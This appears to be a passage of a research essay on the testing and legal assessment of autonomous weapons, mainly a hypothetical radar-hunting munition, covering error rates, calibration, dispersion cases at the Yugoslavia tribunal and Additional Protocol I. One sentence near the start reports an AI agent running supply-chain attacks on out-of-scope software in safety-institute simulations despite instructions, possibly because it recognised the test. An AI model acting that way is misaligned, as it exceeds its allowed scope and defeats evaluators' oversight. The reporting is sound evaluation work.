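A software update can also change a weapon between the range and the battlefield. Retraining makes earlier trials less informative, and it can improve recognition of some targets while worsening recognition of others. In one example, Shaya trained a network on images of 40 vehicle types from one angle and tested it at another, 45 degrees away, where it identified 22.4% correctly. Shaya then included images from the new angle for 30 of the types, keeping the total number of images per type the same. Accuracy on those 30 rose to 68.6%, but accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0%. The network mistook nearly 90% of the images of these ten for one of the 30 types it had seen from that angle.

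The average over all 40 types would have more than doubled, so a tester who looked only at the average would have approved the update. Something similar could happen to the munition if its manufacturer added new recordings of military radars to the training data but no recordings of civilian radars.

How much retesting an update requires is often unclear. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons calls for a review after changes to a model but, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out, does not define a "substantial" update or state how often testers should re-examine a model that keeps learning. Replacing the whole model can change behaviour a great deal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in cyber simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent completed attacks on out-of-scope software in 29.2%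 of runs with one OpenAI model, 6.3% with another and none with a third. The agent may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

A weapon that learns during use changes without anyone updating it. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, points out that a soldier trained on one howitzer can operate any howitzer of that model, whereas two learning weapons of the same model may behave differently after different campaigns. To operate a learning weapon, the soldier would need to know what that particular unit had learned as well as how the model works. In Scherer's hypothetical, a weapon learns in one conflict that snipers often use houses with certain features. In another country, it fires on a house with those features and kills ten civilians. Its officers had previously given the same order to other units of that model without incident.

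A military can keep a weapon that learns from changing during a mission by switching off learning beforehand, and it can test any later changes as it would test an update. The error rate may still drift, because enemies buy new radars and civilians buy new transmitters.

### What the technical remedies guarantee

Calibration makes a classifier's confidence scores match how often it is right. If a calibrated classifier scores a group of objects as 90% likely to be radars, about 90% of them are radars. Engineers check this on recordings with known answers and adjust scores that are too high or too low.

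The adjustment holds for the mix of objects in those recordings. If half of them were radars, the correct confidence for a match from the munition's classifier would be 99%. In the area with 50 radars among 10,000 objects, the correct confidence for the same match is 32%. Engineers can correct for this exactly if they know the new base rate and each kind of object still looks the same. But in war the base rate is usually a guess by intelligence officers, and any error in the guess carries over into the corrected confidence.

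Conformal prediction guarantees a limit on how often a method will be wrong, however poor the classifier. Suppose an engineer takes 999 recordings of civilian transmitters that the classifier has never processed, and ranks them by how badly each fits the label "civilian". The engineer programs the munition to rule out "civilian" for a new signal only if it fits worse than at least 990 of the recordings. If the new signal comes from a civilian transmitter of the same general kind, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at most a 1% chance of being among the worst ten, in which case the munition would wrongly rule out "civilian".

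This guarantee holds only if new signals resemble the old ones, so that a new signal is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. An unfamiliar landscape can break that condition, and an enemy can break it deliberately by using decoys. The guarantee also applies to civilian transmitters as a group, so the method could be wrong far more often about hospital equipment if it were wrong less often about other civilian transmitters. Even when the guarantee holds, the base-rate problem remains, because a 1% error rate across 9,950 civilian objects still produces about 100 errors.

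A warning that an input is unfamiliar would help with some of these problems, but an ordinary classifier often gives none. In Shaya's experiment, the classifier usually labeled a vehicle missing from the training images at the new angle as another vehicle, without marking the answer as doubtful. Designers can add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, but it has to work fast enough for an attack to be stopped. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) assessed such tools for both speed and accuracy.

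Engineers can test these detectors only on kinds of unfamiliarity they have thought of, so the detectors come with no general guarantee. Ngu and colleagues tried a related method, which learns rules for discarding doubtful detections, such as a pedestrian who overlaps a vehicle. On the hardest weather set, the rules raised the share of correct detections from 16% to 54% for an object detector trained in clear weather, and removed very few of the objects it had found. Nearly half of the remaining detections were still wrong, and the rules made no difference to the detectors trained on rain or fog.

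Looking for unfamiliar objects also cannot reveal a change in the base rate, since every object may look familiar. An unexpected number of matches over many flights might reveal the change, but only after the attacks have begun. A simpler check is sometimes enough. Shaya suggests comparing the angle of view, which a radar operator always knows, with the angles in the library, and sending the image to an analyst when they differ greatly. A munition that cannot reach an analyst would have to hold its fire.

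A run-time monitor is a separate and usually simple program that blocks an attack when a stated condition fails. For example, it might stop the munition from diving outside its search area or after its hour has ended. If the monitor works, the crew can rely on those limits even when the neural network behaves strangely. But the monitor relies on sensors, and a jammed satellite receiver could give it the wrong position. It also doesn't block an attack based on a wrongful match inside the search area and within the hour.

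Formal verification gives the strongest guarantee, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. Engineers might prove that the munition's software can never order a dive while its calculated position is outside the boundary, or that no change below a certain size to a particular recording will alter a neural network's output. These proofs require no trials and hold at any base rate, but they assume that the hardware runs the program correctly, and they apply only to what engineers can specify. Nobody can prove that the munition will attack only air-defence radars, because nobody can specify, in terms of the signals it receives, what distinguishes every air-defence radar from everything else.

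## How does the law treat older weapons whose effects are only probable?

No test or proof can rule out a wrongful attack by the radar-hunting munition, and the same is true of an ordinary howitzer. Some shells fall far from where the gunners aimed, and the law has never forbidden a weapon merely because it sometimes misses. One can argue from this precedent that if a commander may lawfully fire a ballistic missile knowing only roughly where it will land, a commander may also launch an autonomous weapon with a known error rate, because the two weapons differ only in degree.

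Even some people who reject the argument's conclusion support its main premise. In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, Wallach (2016) told states that nothing less than a law of physics is absolutely predictable, and that everything else is predictable to some degree, which could in theory be expressed as a probability. In a later article, *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he compared simple autonomous weapons to cruise missiles, because military leaders can do little or nothing to change where a cruise missile strikes after launch.

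Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, favours a broad ban on autonomous weapons. He regards their resemblance to missiles that states already own as an obstacle to a ban, because states will demand a definition that separates the two. He also thinks that learning and greater autonomy can make a weapon more accurate at particular tasks but less predictable overall.

### How far shots fall from the aim point

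Engineers often describe a weapon's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point that contains half of all shots. A missile with a CEP of 100 metres lands more than 100 metres from the aim point half the time.

The CEP also gives the chance of a larger miss if shots scatter equally in every direction and follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. The chance of landing further than a distance r from the aim point is then e^(−r²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the scatter along any one direction. This chance is one half when r equals the CEP, so the chance of landing beyond k times the CEP is:

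2^(−k²)

That is 1 in 16 at twice the CEP and 1 in 512 at three times.

Suppose a commander aims the missile at a headquarters 300 metres from a hospital. About one missile in 512 will land at least that far from the headquarters, but most of those will fall in some other direction. If the hospital is 50 metres square, the chance of a direct hit on it is about 1 in 8,000. The commander can work this out before launch and reduce the risk by moving the aim point or using a more accurate missile.

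Armies already use small probabilities to protect their own soldiers. *Unacceptable Risk* (2015), a study of explosive weapons in towns by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, quotes a US Army manual on mortars. The manual defines a minimum distance between troops and their own side's fire, beyond which a soldier has a less than 0.1% chance of being incapacitated.

PAX doubts that such calculations are adequate for civilians. The models tend to be based on a man in uniform with a helmet, and little public information exists about what level of risk to civilians militaries accept. PAX also argues that the CEP suits calculations of military effectiveness, whereas protecting civilians requires a measure that covers every impact point and adds the reach of blast and fragments. The criticism is fair, because the CEP describes only the closer half of the shots and gives little information about rare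 long misses unless the scatter is normal. However, no radius can cover every possible impact under a normal distribution, because the chance of a longer miss never falls to zero.

Real artillery can depart from this model. Gun wear and variations in the propellant make individual shells fall differently. A wrong wind estimate can push a whole salvo in the same direction, so the shells miss together, much as munitions do when they share a software fault.

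### Rockets on Zagreb

On 2 and 3 May 1995, Milan Martić, president of a breakaway Serb territory in Croatia, ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb. According to IWPR, which reports on war crimes trials, the attacks killed seven people and wounded more than 200.

The case against Milan Martić for the rocket attacks depended heavily on how the rockets scattered. *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2007), the trial judgment of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), describes the M-87 Orkan as an unguided rocket with a maximum range of 50 kilometres. Martić's forces fired it from 47 to 51 kilometres away. At maximum range, its dispersion error was about 1,000 metres in any direction. Each rocket released 288 bomblets over about two hectares, and each bomblet contained 420 pellets.

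Martić's lawyers argued that Zagreb contained military targets, including the defence ministry and an airport. The judges held that it made no difference whether such targets were there, because at that range the rocket was "incapable of hitting specific targets". They convicted Martić, and, according to IWPR, the appeals chamber later confirmed his guilt on 16 counts.

The judges did not say how much dispersion would have been acceptable, and they had little need to, because an error of a kilometre in a dense city far exceeds any plausible limit. It is somewhat unclear whether they objected to the rocket itself or only to this use of it. Their reasoning relied on the firing range "in this specific instance", but they then called the Orkan an indiscriminate weapon.

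The distinction matters for the argument from precedent. If the range and the city were decisive, the same rocket might be lawful against a large army camp in open country. By analogy, the radar-hunting munition might be lawful over a desert but unlawful over a town, even with the same error rate per object assessed. Either reading of the judgment has some basis, because a treaty rule against indiscriminate attacks covers both attacks that are not directed at a specific military target and weapons that cannot be.

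### The 200-metre standard

Dispersion mattered for a different reason in the trial of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general. In August 1995, Croatian forces shelled Knin and three other towns during an offensive against Serb-held territory. The dispute was over what the artillery crews had aimed at, not whether they could hit roughly what they aimed at. The trial judges decided this mainly from where the shells had landed.

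At Gotovina's trial, the judges assumed that the gunners had aimed at a lawful target if the shell landed within 200 metres of it. They treated any shell that landed further away as evidence of an unlawful attack. Just under 5% of the shells landed beyond that limit, according to Opinio Juris' *Significant Problems with the Gotovina Expert Report (Updated)* (2012). The judges sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison, largely because of this analysis. Huffman (2012), in *Margin of Error*, argued that the appeals chamber should set the judgment aside, partly to protect civilians in future wars.

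In November 2012 all five appeal judges agreed that the 200-metre limit had no basis in the evidence, as ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary for Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* (2012) records. Extracts from the full judgment, collected by Voudouri, in *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, show how widely the witnesses had differed:

| Witness | Error range | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Konings, prosecution expert | 18 to 60 metres | His case study used a distance of 14.5 kilometres, but many of the Croatian guns were 3.5 to 12.5 kilometres further away |
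| Rajčić, Gotovina's artillery chief | 70 to 75 metres | His figure covered only 130-millimetre guns |
| Leslie, prosecution witness | 400 metres | He did not explicitly account for wind and temperature |

The trial judges rejected Leslie's figure partly because it left out the weather, but they didn't use the weather to justify their own figure either. They also applied their figure to every town and every weapon, including rocket launchers that two of the witnesses considered less precise than the guns.

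The CEP formula shows why the choice of limit mattered so much. If the gunners aimed every shell at a lawful target and the shells' scatter followed a normal distribution, a CEP of about 96 metres would put 5% of them more than 200 metres from their targets. That CEP is not much larger than the error range Rajčić gave, although he may not have meant a CEP. The 5% figure is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that anyone fired at civilians.

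The longest misses are harder to explain this way. With the same CEP, only about one shell in 160,000 would land more than 400 metres from its target, but the defence's own count, reported in tportal's *Gotovina defence*, was 13 out of at least 1,205. Less accurate weapons, faulty ammunition or an error shared by a whole salvo could have caused these misses. The shells may also have been aimed at lawful targets that the judges had not identified, or deliberately at civilian areas. The distances alone are not enough to tell which of these explanations is correct.

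The appeal judges acquitted Gotovina and his co-defendant by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that the gunners might have fired at moving targets in Knin, such as military trucks. It also found that, without a dependable error range, even the impacts farthest from known military targets left reasonable doubt about whether the gunners had aimed at lawful targets.

Judge Agius dissented. According to SENSE, a centre that documents the tribunal's work, he pointed out that at least 900 projectiles fell on Knin in a day and a half, and that at least 50 of them landed 300 to 700 metres from the nearest military target. He also accused the majority of contradicting itself by inferring from a direct hit on a police car that the artillery could hit a moving vehicle, while allowing for misses of hundreds of metres against fixed targets with known coordinates. A single hit among at least 900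 projectiles could be luck, which weakens the majority's inference.

The tribunal therefore used dispersion as evidence of two different things. In Martić's case, it showed that nobody could have directed the weapon at a lawful target. In Gotovina's case, it was meant to show what the gunners had intended, but the inference failed because nobody had established the error range for those guns at those distances on those days. A court examining a strike by the radar-hunting munition would face a similar difficulty if the only available error rate came from a test range in another climate.

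### A number for mines, design features for cluster munitions

Treaties can regulate an unreliable weapon before anyone uses it, for example by setting a maximum failure rate. Amended Protocol II, the mines protocol of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, does this. It has been in force since December 1998, and the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* lists 106 parties. The weapons it regulates must "strictly comply" with a technical annex. The annex covers self-destruction and self-deactivation, among other subjects, according to UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*.

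The annex sets two limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that disables it, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one activated mine in a thousand still works after 120 days. If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, the limits allow up to 1,000 to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days and up to ten to still work after 120 days.

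The second limit relies on a back-up mechanism. If exactly 10% of the mines fail to destroy themselves, the back-up must work in at least 99% of those. That is easy if the two mechanisms fail for unrelated reasons, and harder if, say, the same cold weather affects both. To demonstrate the combined rate directly with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need to test 2,995 mines and find that every one stopped working on time. The annex doesn't specify a confidence level, so two states could test the same mine and reach different conclusions about whether it complies.

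These limits concern how long a mine stays dangerous. A scattered mine that kills a child on its third day does not count as a failure under the annex. The limits are therefore a precedent for writing probabilities into the law of weapons, but not for setting an acceptable rate of wrongful attacks.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 takes a different approach. Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and can kill people years later. The convention bans these weapons without stating a permitted failure rate. A weapon with submunitions escapes the ban only if it has all of these features:

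- fewer than ten submunitions
- a weight of more than four kilograms for each submunition
- a design that makes each submunition detect and engage a single target object
- an electronic self-destruction mechanism in each submunition
- an electronic self-deactivation feature in each submunition

The United States has not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but in 2008 the Pentagon set a limit on failure rates. After 2018, US forces were to stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. The Pentagon replaced this policy in 2017, before the deadline, and allowed commanders to keep older types.

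Even a 1% dud rate leaves many duds when the number of bomblets is large. A hundred rockets with 288 bomblets each, like those that hit Zagreb, would leave about 288 unexploded bomblets at a 1% rate and about 2,880 at 10%. The rate in war is also hard to predict. Bomblets that land on hard, level ground in a test are more likely to explode than those that land in mud or get caught in trees. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, clearance teams found far more unexploded M85 bomblets than a 1% rate would have left, even though this Israeli type had a self-destruct mechanism.

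A numerical limit addresses the harm directly and lets engineers choose how to meet it. But its reliability depends on testing, and a dud rate changes between the test range and the battlefield for much the same reasons as a classifier's error rate. Inspectors can check design features by taking a weapon apart, but the M85 shows that a feature can be present and still not work well enough, which may be one reason to require several features together.

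One of the convention's five features, that each submunition detects and engages a single target object, is particularly relevant to autonomous weapons. Such a submunition uses its sensors to find a target, typically a vehicle, within a small area. The states that wrote the convention therefore did not consider this kind of machine selection a sufficient reason for a ban. But they did not approve every use of such weapons, and they set no limit on how often the sensors may select the wrong vehicle.

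### Whether a recognition error is like a miss

A miss and a recognition error can kill the same number of people, but they have different causes. Dispersion is scatter around a point that a person chose. If the missile misses the headquarters, it will probably hit something nearby, and the commander can check a map to see what is there. If the radar-hunting munition misidentifies a civilian radar as a military one, the target itself changes, and better guidance would make the munition more likely to destroy the civilian radar.

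Dispersion and recognition errors also put different people at risk. The danger from a missile's dispersion falls steeply with distance from the aim point. With a CEP of 100 metres, someone two kilometres away is practically safe. The danger from a recognition error depends on resemblance to a target, so an airport radar ten kilometres from the nearest enemy could be in more danger than a farmhouse 300 metres from a real air-defence battery. To reduce the danger from recognition errors, the commander has to know where objects resembling the target are.

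A shell's dispersion is also more stable than the share of the munition's attacks that are wrongful. The number of lawful targets in the area changes that share, as in the earlier example of the two search areas, but doesn't affect a shell's scatter. Crews can also correct for wind and temperature if they measure them.

People make recognition errors too. An officer may mistake a school for a barracks, and a missile with a small CEP will then destroy the school. That mistake concerns one identifiable building and happens before launch, when a colleague might still notice it. With an autonomous munition, the corresponding mistake happens after launch, and nobody reviews it unless the munition can refer the target to an operator. This difference in timing seems more important than whether a human or a machine makes the error.

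Wallach compares autonomous weapons with cruise missiles, using the example of a four-legged robot that carries explosives to coordinates chosen by a person. While it walks, the military outpost at those coordinates becomes a makeshift hospital. The robot closely resembles a cruise missile, but it doesn't recognize or select targets, so it falls outside the GGE's provisionally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. The comparison is therefore most convincing for weapons that the present debate does not cover.

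Supporters of the argument from precedent can reply that many older weapons, most obviously homing weapons, also select what they hit. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, traces homing weapons to the Bat, a radar-guided glide bomb that the US Navy used against ships in 1945, and to heat-seeking missiles that entered combat in 1958. Once fired, these weapons could complete an attack without help. But CNAS describes "fire-and-forget" weapons as homing in on specific targets or aim points that operators had selected. A heat-seeking missile may abandon its target for a flare or another aircraft, which is a recognition error, but its operator still chose one aircraft to attack. The crew of the radar-hunting munition chooses only a class of objects and an area.

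Existing anti-radar weapons such as the Harpy select targets in the same way as the munition. Militaries have bought and used such weapons for years, which is some evidence that states consider them lawful. But using this practice as a precedent is partly circular, because states are now debating how to regulate these weapons, among others.

Mines are the oldest example, and on balance they weaken the argument from precedent. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, as printed by the National Academies, defines them as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". An anti-personnel mine therefore "selects" its victim, though only in the crudest sense. Wallach calls these mines the dumbest and most indiscriminate autonomous weapons, and counts 162 countries committed to the treaty. States first limited how long scattered mines could remain active,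 and most states later gave up anti-personnel mines altogether, including very reliable ones.

The treaty's definition excludes mines designed to be set off only by vehicles. The exemption in the cluster munitions convention likewise covers submunitions that engage a single object. Older law has therefore restricted weapons that find vehicles and equipment less than weapons that find people. A munition that searches for radars in a small, well-surveyed area could reasonably be treated with similar leniency, because its crew can list most of the objects it might mistake for a target. These precedents offer much less support for a weapon that searches a town for fighters, even if its error rate in tests is lower.

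## What does the law of war require a commander to foresee?

The treaties on mines and cluster munitions cover only those weapons. The general rules on attacks, which also apply to the radar-hunting munition, are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. None of its articles sets a permitted error rate. Some forbid certain attacks no matter how careful the attacker is, while others require only a reasonable judgement or feasible effort.

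| Article | Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 51(4) | No attack with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited | A result, which care alone does not satisfy |
| 51(5)(b) | No attack that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm | A reasonable judgement before the attack |
| 50(1) and 52(3) | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian, and presume that a normally civilian object is not in military use | A reasonable judgement, with a presumption against attack |
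| 57 | Take constant care, verify targets and choose means that minimise civilian harm | Mostly feasible effort |
| 36 | Determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | A finding by the state |

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey have not. Its core rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions still bind these states as customary law, which comes from what states generally do and accept as legally required. *Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) therefore applies its conclusions about opaque weapons to every armed force.

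Customary law is less settled on doubt about whether a target is protected and on weapons reviews. The Pentagon's law of war manual used to state that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. In 2023 the Pentagon revised it to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Kwik and Van Engers report disagreement over whether states outside the protocol must review their weapons. The United States has done so since 1974, before the protocol existed. A weapon that cannot distinguish between targets is unlawful whether or not a state has reviewed it.

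### Weapons that cannot be aimed or limited

Article 51(4) can prohibit a weapon altogether or only one use of it. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, says that debates about new weapons often confuse the two. A soldier can use a lawful weapon such as a rifle unlawfully, by shooting a civilian, but biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops. A lawyer examining the munition must ask first whether anyone could direct it at military radars in any setting, and then whether this crew can do so in this area. An error rate measured over a desert is good evidence on the first question, but weak evidence on the second if the crew plans to launch over a town.

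The article does not require perfect accuracy. Kwik and Van Engers cite the view that lawyers should judge a weapon on its overall performance rather than on isolated malfunctions. They also cite a stricter view that a weapon is unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will perform unforeseeably. The two views are compatible if a measured error counts as foreseeable. A munition that mistakes 1% of civilian signals for military radars under known conditions would then be imperfect, but its errors would be foreseeable. Its behaviour in untested conditions is the more serious legal problem.

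The word "specific" causes more difficulty, because the munition's crew has chosen only a class of objects and an area. On a strict reading, the commander must have a particular radar in mind. A looser reading requires only that the commander have good reason to expect that whatever the munition strikes will be a military radar. The long service of weapons such as the Harpy gives the looser reading some support. But on that reading the error rate in the chosen area is very important, because the commander has little else on which to base that expectation.

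An error rate is much less useful for judging whether a weapon's effects can be limited. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, recalls the International Court of Justice's concern that nobody can contain the destructive force of nuclear weapons "in either space or time". The munition, by contrast, has a small warhead and stops searching after an hour. A lawyer would mainly want to know whether its boundary and timer work, and engineers can partly prove that they do.

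### What the commander could expect

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I compares the civilian harm that an attack "may be expected to cause" with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both are judged on the information available before the attack. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. Lawyers call this the reasonable-commander standard.

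This standard requires more than an honest belief. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. He had feared that Soviet troops would pursue him. They never did, but the judges found that he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary. Under this later standard, a court would also ask whether he had made reasonable use of the information available to him.

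According to Kwik and Van Engers, the law requires commanders to consider the available intelligence, the characteristics of each weapon and anything in the surroundings that could affect its accuracy, but does not penalise them for accidents, bad luck or reasonable mistakes. Test reports are part of the information available to a commander, and one who ignores a known error rate would find it hard to meet this standard.

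A commander can also misread the rate, for example by taking a 1% rate of false matches to mean that 1% of attacks will go wrong. A court might forgive a commander who made this mistake under fire, but it should be less forgiving of the staff who wrote the launch instructions, because they had time to work out what the rate meant in the planned area.

A commander who correctly estimates the harm must still judge whether it is excessive. In *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill*, Schuller (2019), a US Marine Corps officer at the Naval War College, gives the example of bombing an orphanage to kill one enemy soldier on its roof, which most military leaders would reject. He thinks a ban on any attack that might kill a single civilian would ensure defeat. People disagree about where the limit is between these extremes. Schuller points out that engineers can program a limit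 such as five civilian deaths, but any such number is only a proxy for the legal judgement.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilian protection could weaken if militaries substitute probabilistic outputs for the qualitative judgements the law requires. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* is more optimistic, concluding that AI will probably make some indeterminate elements of targeting law more objective. Both could be right, because better data may help a commander predict how many people an attack will kill, but someone still has to decide whether that is too many.

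### How certain an attacker must be

The rules on doubt do not specify how much doubt rules out an attack. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol, planners must seek more information to verify a target if they have even slight doubt. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after commanders have assessed the information reasonably available to them. In the Galić judgment, the ICTY asked whether it was reasonable to believe that the target was military. The Obama administration went further in 2013 by requiring "near certainty" for drone strikes outside active war zones, but as policy rather than law.

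Some lawyers prefer to make the required certainty depend on what is at stake. Soldiers under fire could then act on weaker evidence than planners with a week to study a building. This fits how armies operate, but it also lets commanders justify acting on weak evidence by citing the target's importance. The crew launching the radar-hunting munition is usually in a situation closer to the planners', because it chooses the area and can often delay the launch.

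A person can feel "reasonably sure" without giving a probability, but programmers have to choose one. Schuller describes a hypothetical unmanned submarine that combines radio signals, sounds and movements into a percentage certainty that an object is an enemy submarine. The unmanned submarine attacks if the percentage exceeds a cutoff set by humans, unless another rule forbids it, for example because the object is in a harbour or near an unidentified vessel.

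A confidence score calibrated on the test range can be far too high where targets are rarer, so a commander who relies only on a cutoff score has not resolved the doubt about whether a target is lawful.

Article 52(3)'s presumption about objects is also limited to those normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. An unidentified transmitter on a hill may not fall into this category, so the crew may have to rely on the broader duty to verify targets.

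### What is feasible

Article 57 requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that their targets are military. Hua quotes the usual definition of feasible as "practicable or practically possible", taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. In 2000 a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY prosecutor described the obligation as "high but not absolute". It added that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily show that they are inadequate.

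The committee's reasoning helps a commander who uses a well-tested munition, because a low error rate is evidence that the precautions generally work. But the committee was considering precautions across a whole campaign, so its reasoning would not excuse a particular launch over an area the commander knew was full of civilian transmitters.

Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm when choosing their weapons, so the alternatives matter. If an aircraft crew could identify and destroy the same radar with half the risk to civilians and little extra danger to themselves, using the munition could breach Article 57 even if its error rate were low. If the aircraft would probably be shot down, the munition might be the only feasible option, but the attack would still have to satisfy the other articles.

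Commanders must also consider how the munition will react to its surroundings and to enemy countermeasures. Kwik and Van Engers observe that commanders are used to judging wind, visibility and distance, but may struggle to imagine how a small change in the surroundings will affect software. An average error rate does little to help them predict this unless the report also breaks it down by condition.

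Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to be cancelled if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military. If the munition has no radio link, nothing can become apparent to its crew after launch. The crew could argue that it had nothing to cancel, but it would then have to justify launching without a link if one was feasible.

Much of what the law requires a commander to foresee remains open to interpretation. Hua finds that the law offers little guidance on the duty of "constant care" in Article 57(1), and that a well-known expert manual on cyber operations gives only general advice on it. Völkerrechtsblog's profile of Jonathan Kwik, who co-wrote *Algorithmic fog of war*, lists a similar manual on AI in warfare as a project running from 2025 to 2027.

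### Is a wrong target incidental harm?

Suppose a desert area and a town each contain five military radars, but the desert area has ten other transmitters and the town has 1,000. The munition still detects 95% of the military radars and mistakes 1% of the other transmitters for them. About 98% of its matches will be military radars in the desert, compared with only about 32% in the town.

Lawyers disagree about which rule covers the risk of a wrong match. One approach treats it as expected civilian harm under the proportionality rule, much as a commander would treat the chance that a missile aimed at a headquarters will hit a nearby hospital. If a strike on the wrong transmitter kills two civilians on average, the expected toll from misidentification is about 1.4 deaths for each attack over the town. A commander might argue that this toll isn't excessive if destroying the radar would save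 a large force of aircraft.

The other approach treats the danger as a question of distinction. Article 51(5)(b) concerns "incidental" harm, a side effect of attacking something military. If the munition dives at a hospital's transmitter, it is attacking the hospital, and there is no military advantage to weigh against the deaths. The commander therefore has to meet the duties on doubt and verification first, however valuable the intended radar is.

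The distinction approach is more convincing for the town. Without it, a sufficiently valuable radar could justify a launch that would probably hit a civilian object. But distinction alone leaves out some of the harm in the desert. If a 98% chance of striking a radar satisfies the rule, the commander need not consider the other 2%, even though over 100 attacks the commander should expect the munition to strike about two civilian transmitters and kill about four people.

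It would be better to apply both rules in order. The commander would first need enough confidence that the munition will strike a military radar, and would then count the remaining risk of a wrong strike as expected harm. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* supports a similar order for systems that help people choose targets, arguing that constant care and precautions must be exhausted before and during the proportionality assessment. The commander would assess how likely the munition is to strike the wrong thing in the first step and how much harm that would do in the second, so this order doesn't count the same risk twice.

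### Four theories of lawful predictability

Several lawyers have tried to derive a test of predictability from these duties. Schuller argues that the law forbids people to create a system when its combination of authority and capabilities is so extensive that they cannot reasonably predict whether it can be used lawfully. Capabilities include the vehicle, sensors, weapons and ability to loiter, while authority depends on what the software is allowed to do. A flexible program might be acceptable in a slow vehicle with a short range but not in a heavily armed aircraft that can loiter for days.

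The munition probably passes this test in the desert. Schuller uses similar reasoning in his submarine example, since there are few civilians or civilian objects at the depths where military submarines operate. He thinks telling fighters from civilians in a crowded city is much harder for current technology. Given its 32% figure, the munition would probably fail the test in the town.

According to Hua, Schuller thinks the law requires only behaviour relevant to legal compliance to be reasonably predictable. The munition may therefore take an unpredictable route through its search area, as long as what it attacks is predictable. Nor does the law require a human to approve each attack shortly beforehand. Schuller rejects near-certainty as unattainable, but thinks any standard below reasonable predictability would invite operators to blame the computer.

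The test is somewhat circular, because it is whether people can reasonably predict compliance with rules that themselves depend partly on reasonable predictions. It is still useful to designers and reviewers, who can apply it before any commander considers a particular attack.

Peter Margulies's standard of "dynamic diligence" (2017) places more weight on human intervention. According to Hua, it requires that a weapon trigger human review in riskier settings, such as towns with civilians, and that people be able to override it at any time. Margulies does not require human approval for every attack. There may be too little time for it, and he considers it an empirical question whether human input protects civilians or adds to the danger.

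Over the desert, the munition could attack without approval as long as its crew could call it off. Over the town, it would have to send each match to an operator for approval and hold its fire if jamming broke the link. This would help only if the operator had better information than the munition, such as a camera image or a list of civilian transmitters. The munition also needs a trigger for requesting approval. A map that marks the town is more dependable than a low confidence score from the classifier, because the classifier can give a wrong match a high score.

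Hua accepts Schuller's test as a minimum but objects to a compulsory override, because a future weapon that learns might find a less harmful target that its supervisor would reject as counterintuitive. In Hua's example, a supervisor overrides a weapon's plan to strike a target where ten civilians would die. The supervisor's choice kills fewer people in the printed text, which seems to be an error, since the example supports Hua's argument only if that choice kills more.

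Hua's own standard is "optimal predictability". Compliance must be reasonably predictable, and the probability of compliance must be as high as is feasible. A soldier in combat cannot compare every option, but a program might do so with little extra effort, so better technology would raise what the law requires. The munition's 98% in the desert might therefore not be enough if a cheap second sensor could improve it, and in the town the munition would fail the minimum requirement of reasonable predictability.

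Schuller's work suggests an objection to this proposal. He argues that AI needs numerical goals, and that some legal standards, such as the ban on causing unnecessary suffering, are very hard to express as numbers. A program can minimise estimated civilian deaths, but that is not the same as maximising compliance with the law. Hua's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Unlike war, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner in every game. Hua's suggestion that weapons should train with many different operators is more practical, because some people trust a machine too much and others override it when it is right.

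Kwik and Van Engers acknowledge that no rule explicitly prohibits opaque AI, but argue that a state could not use a fully opaque weapon while meeting all its duties. Commanders who don't understand how the surroundings affect the weapon can take only limited precautions. They need a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will work in the situation at hand, but they don't have to follow the algorithm's internal steps. Knowing how inputs affect outputs may be enough.

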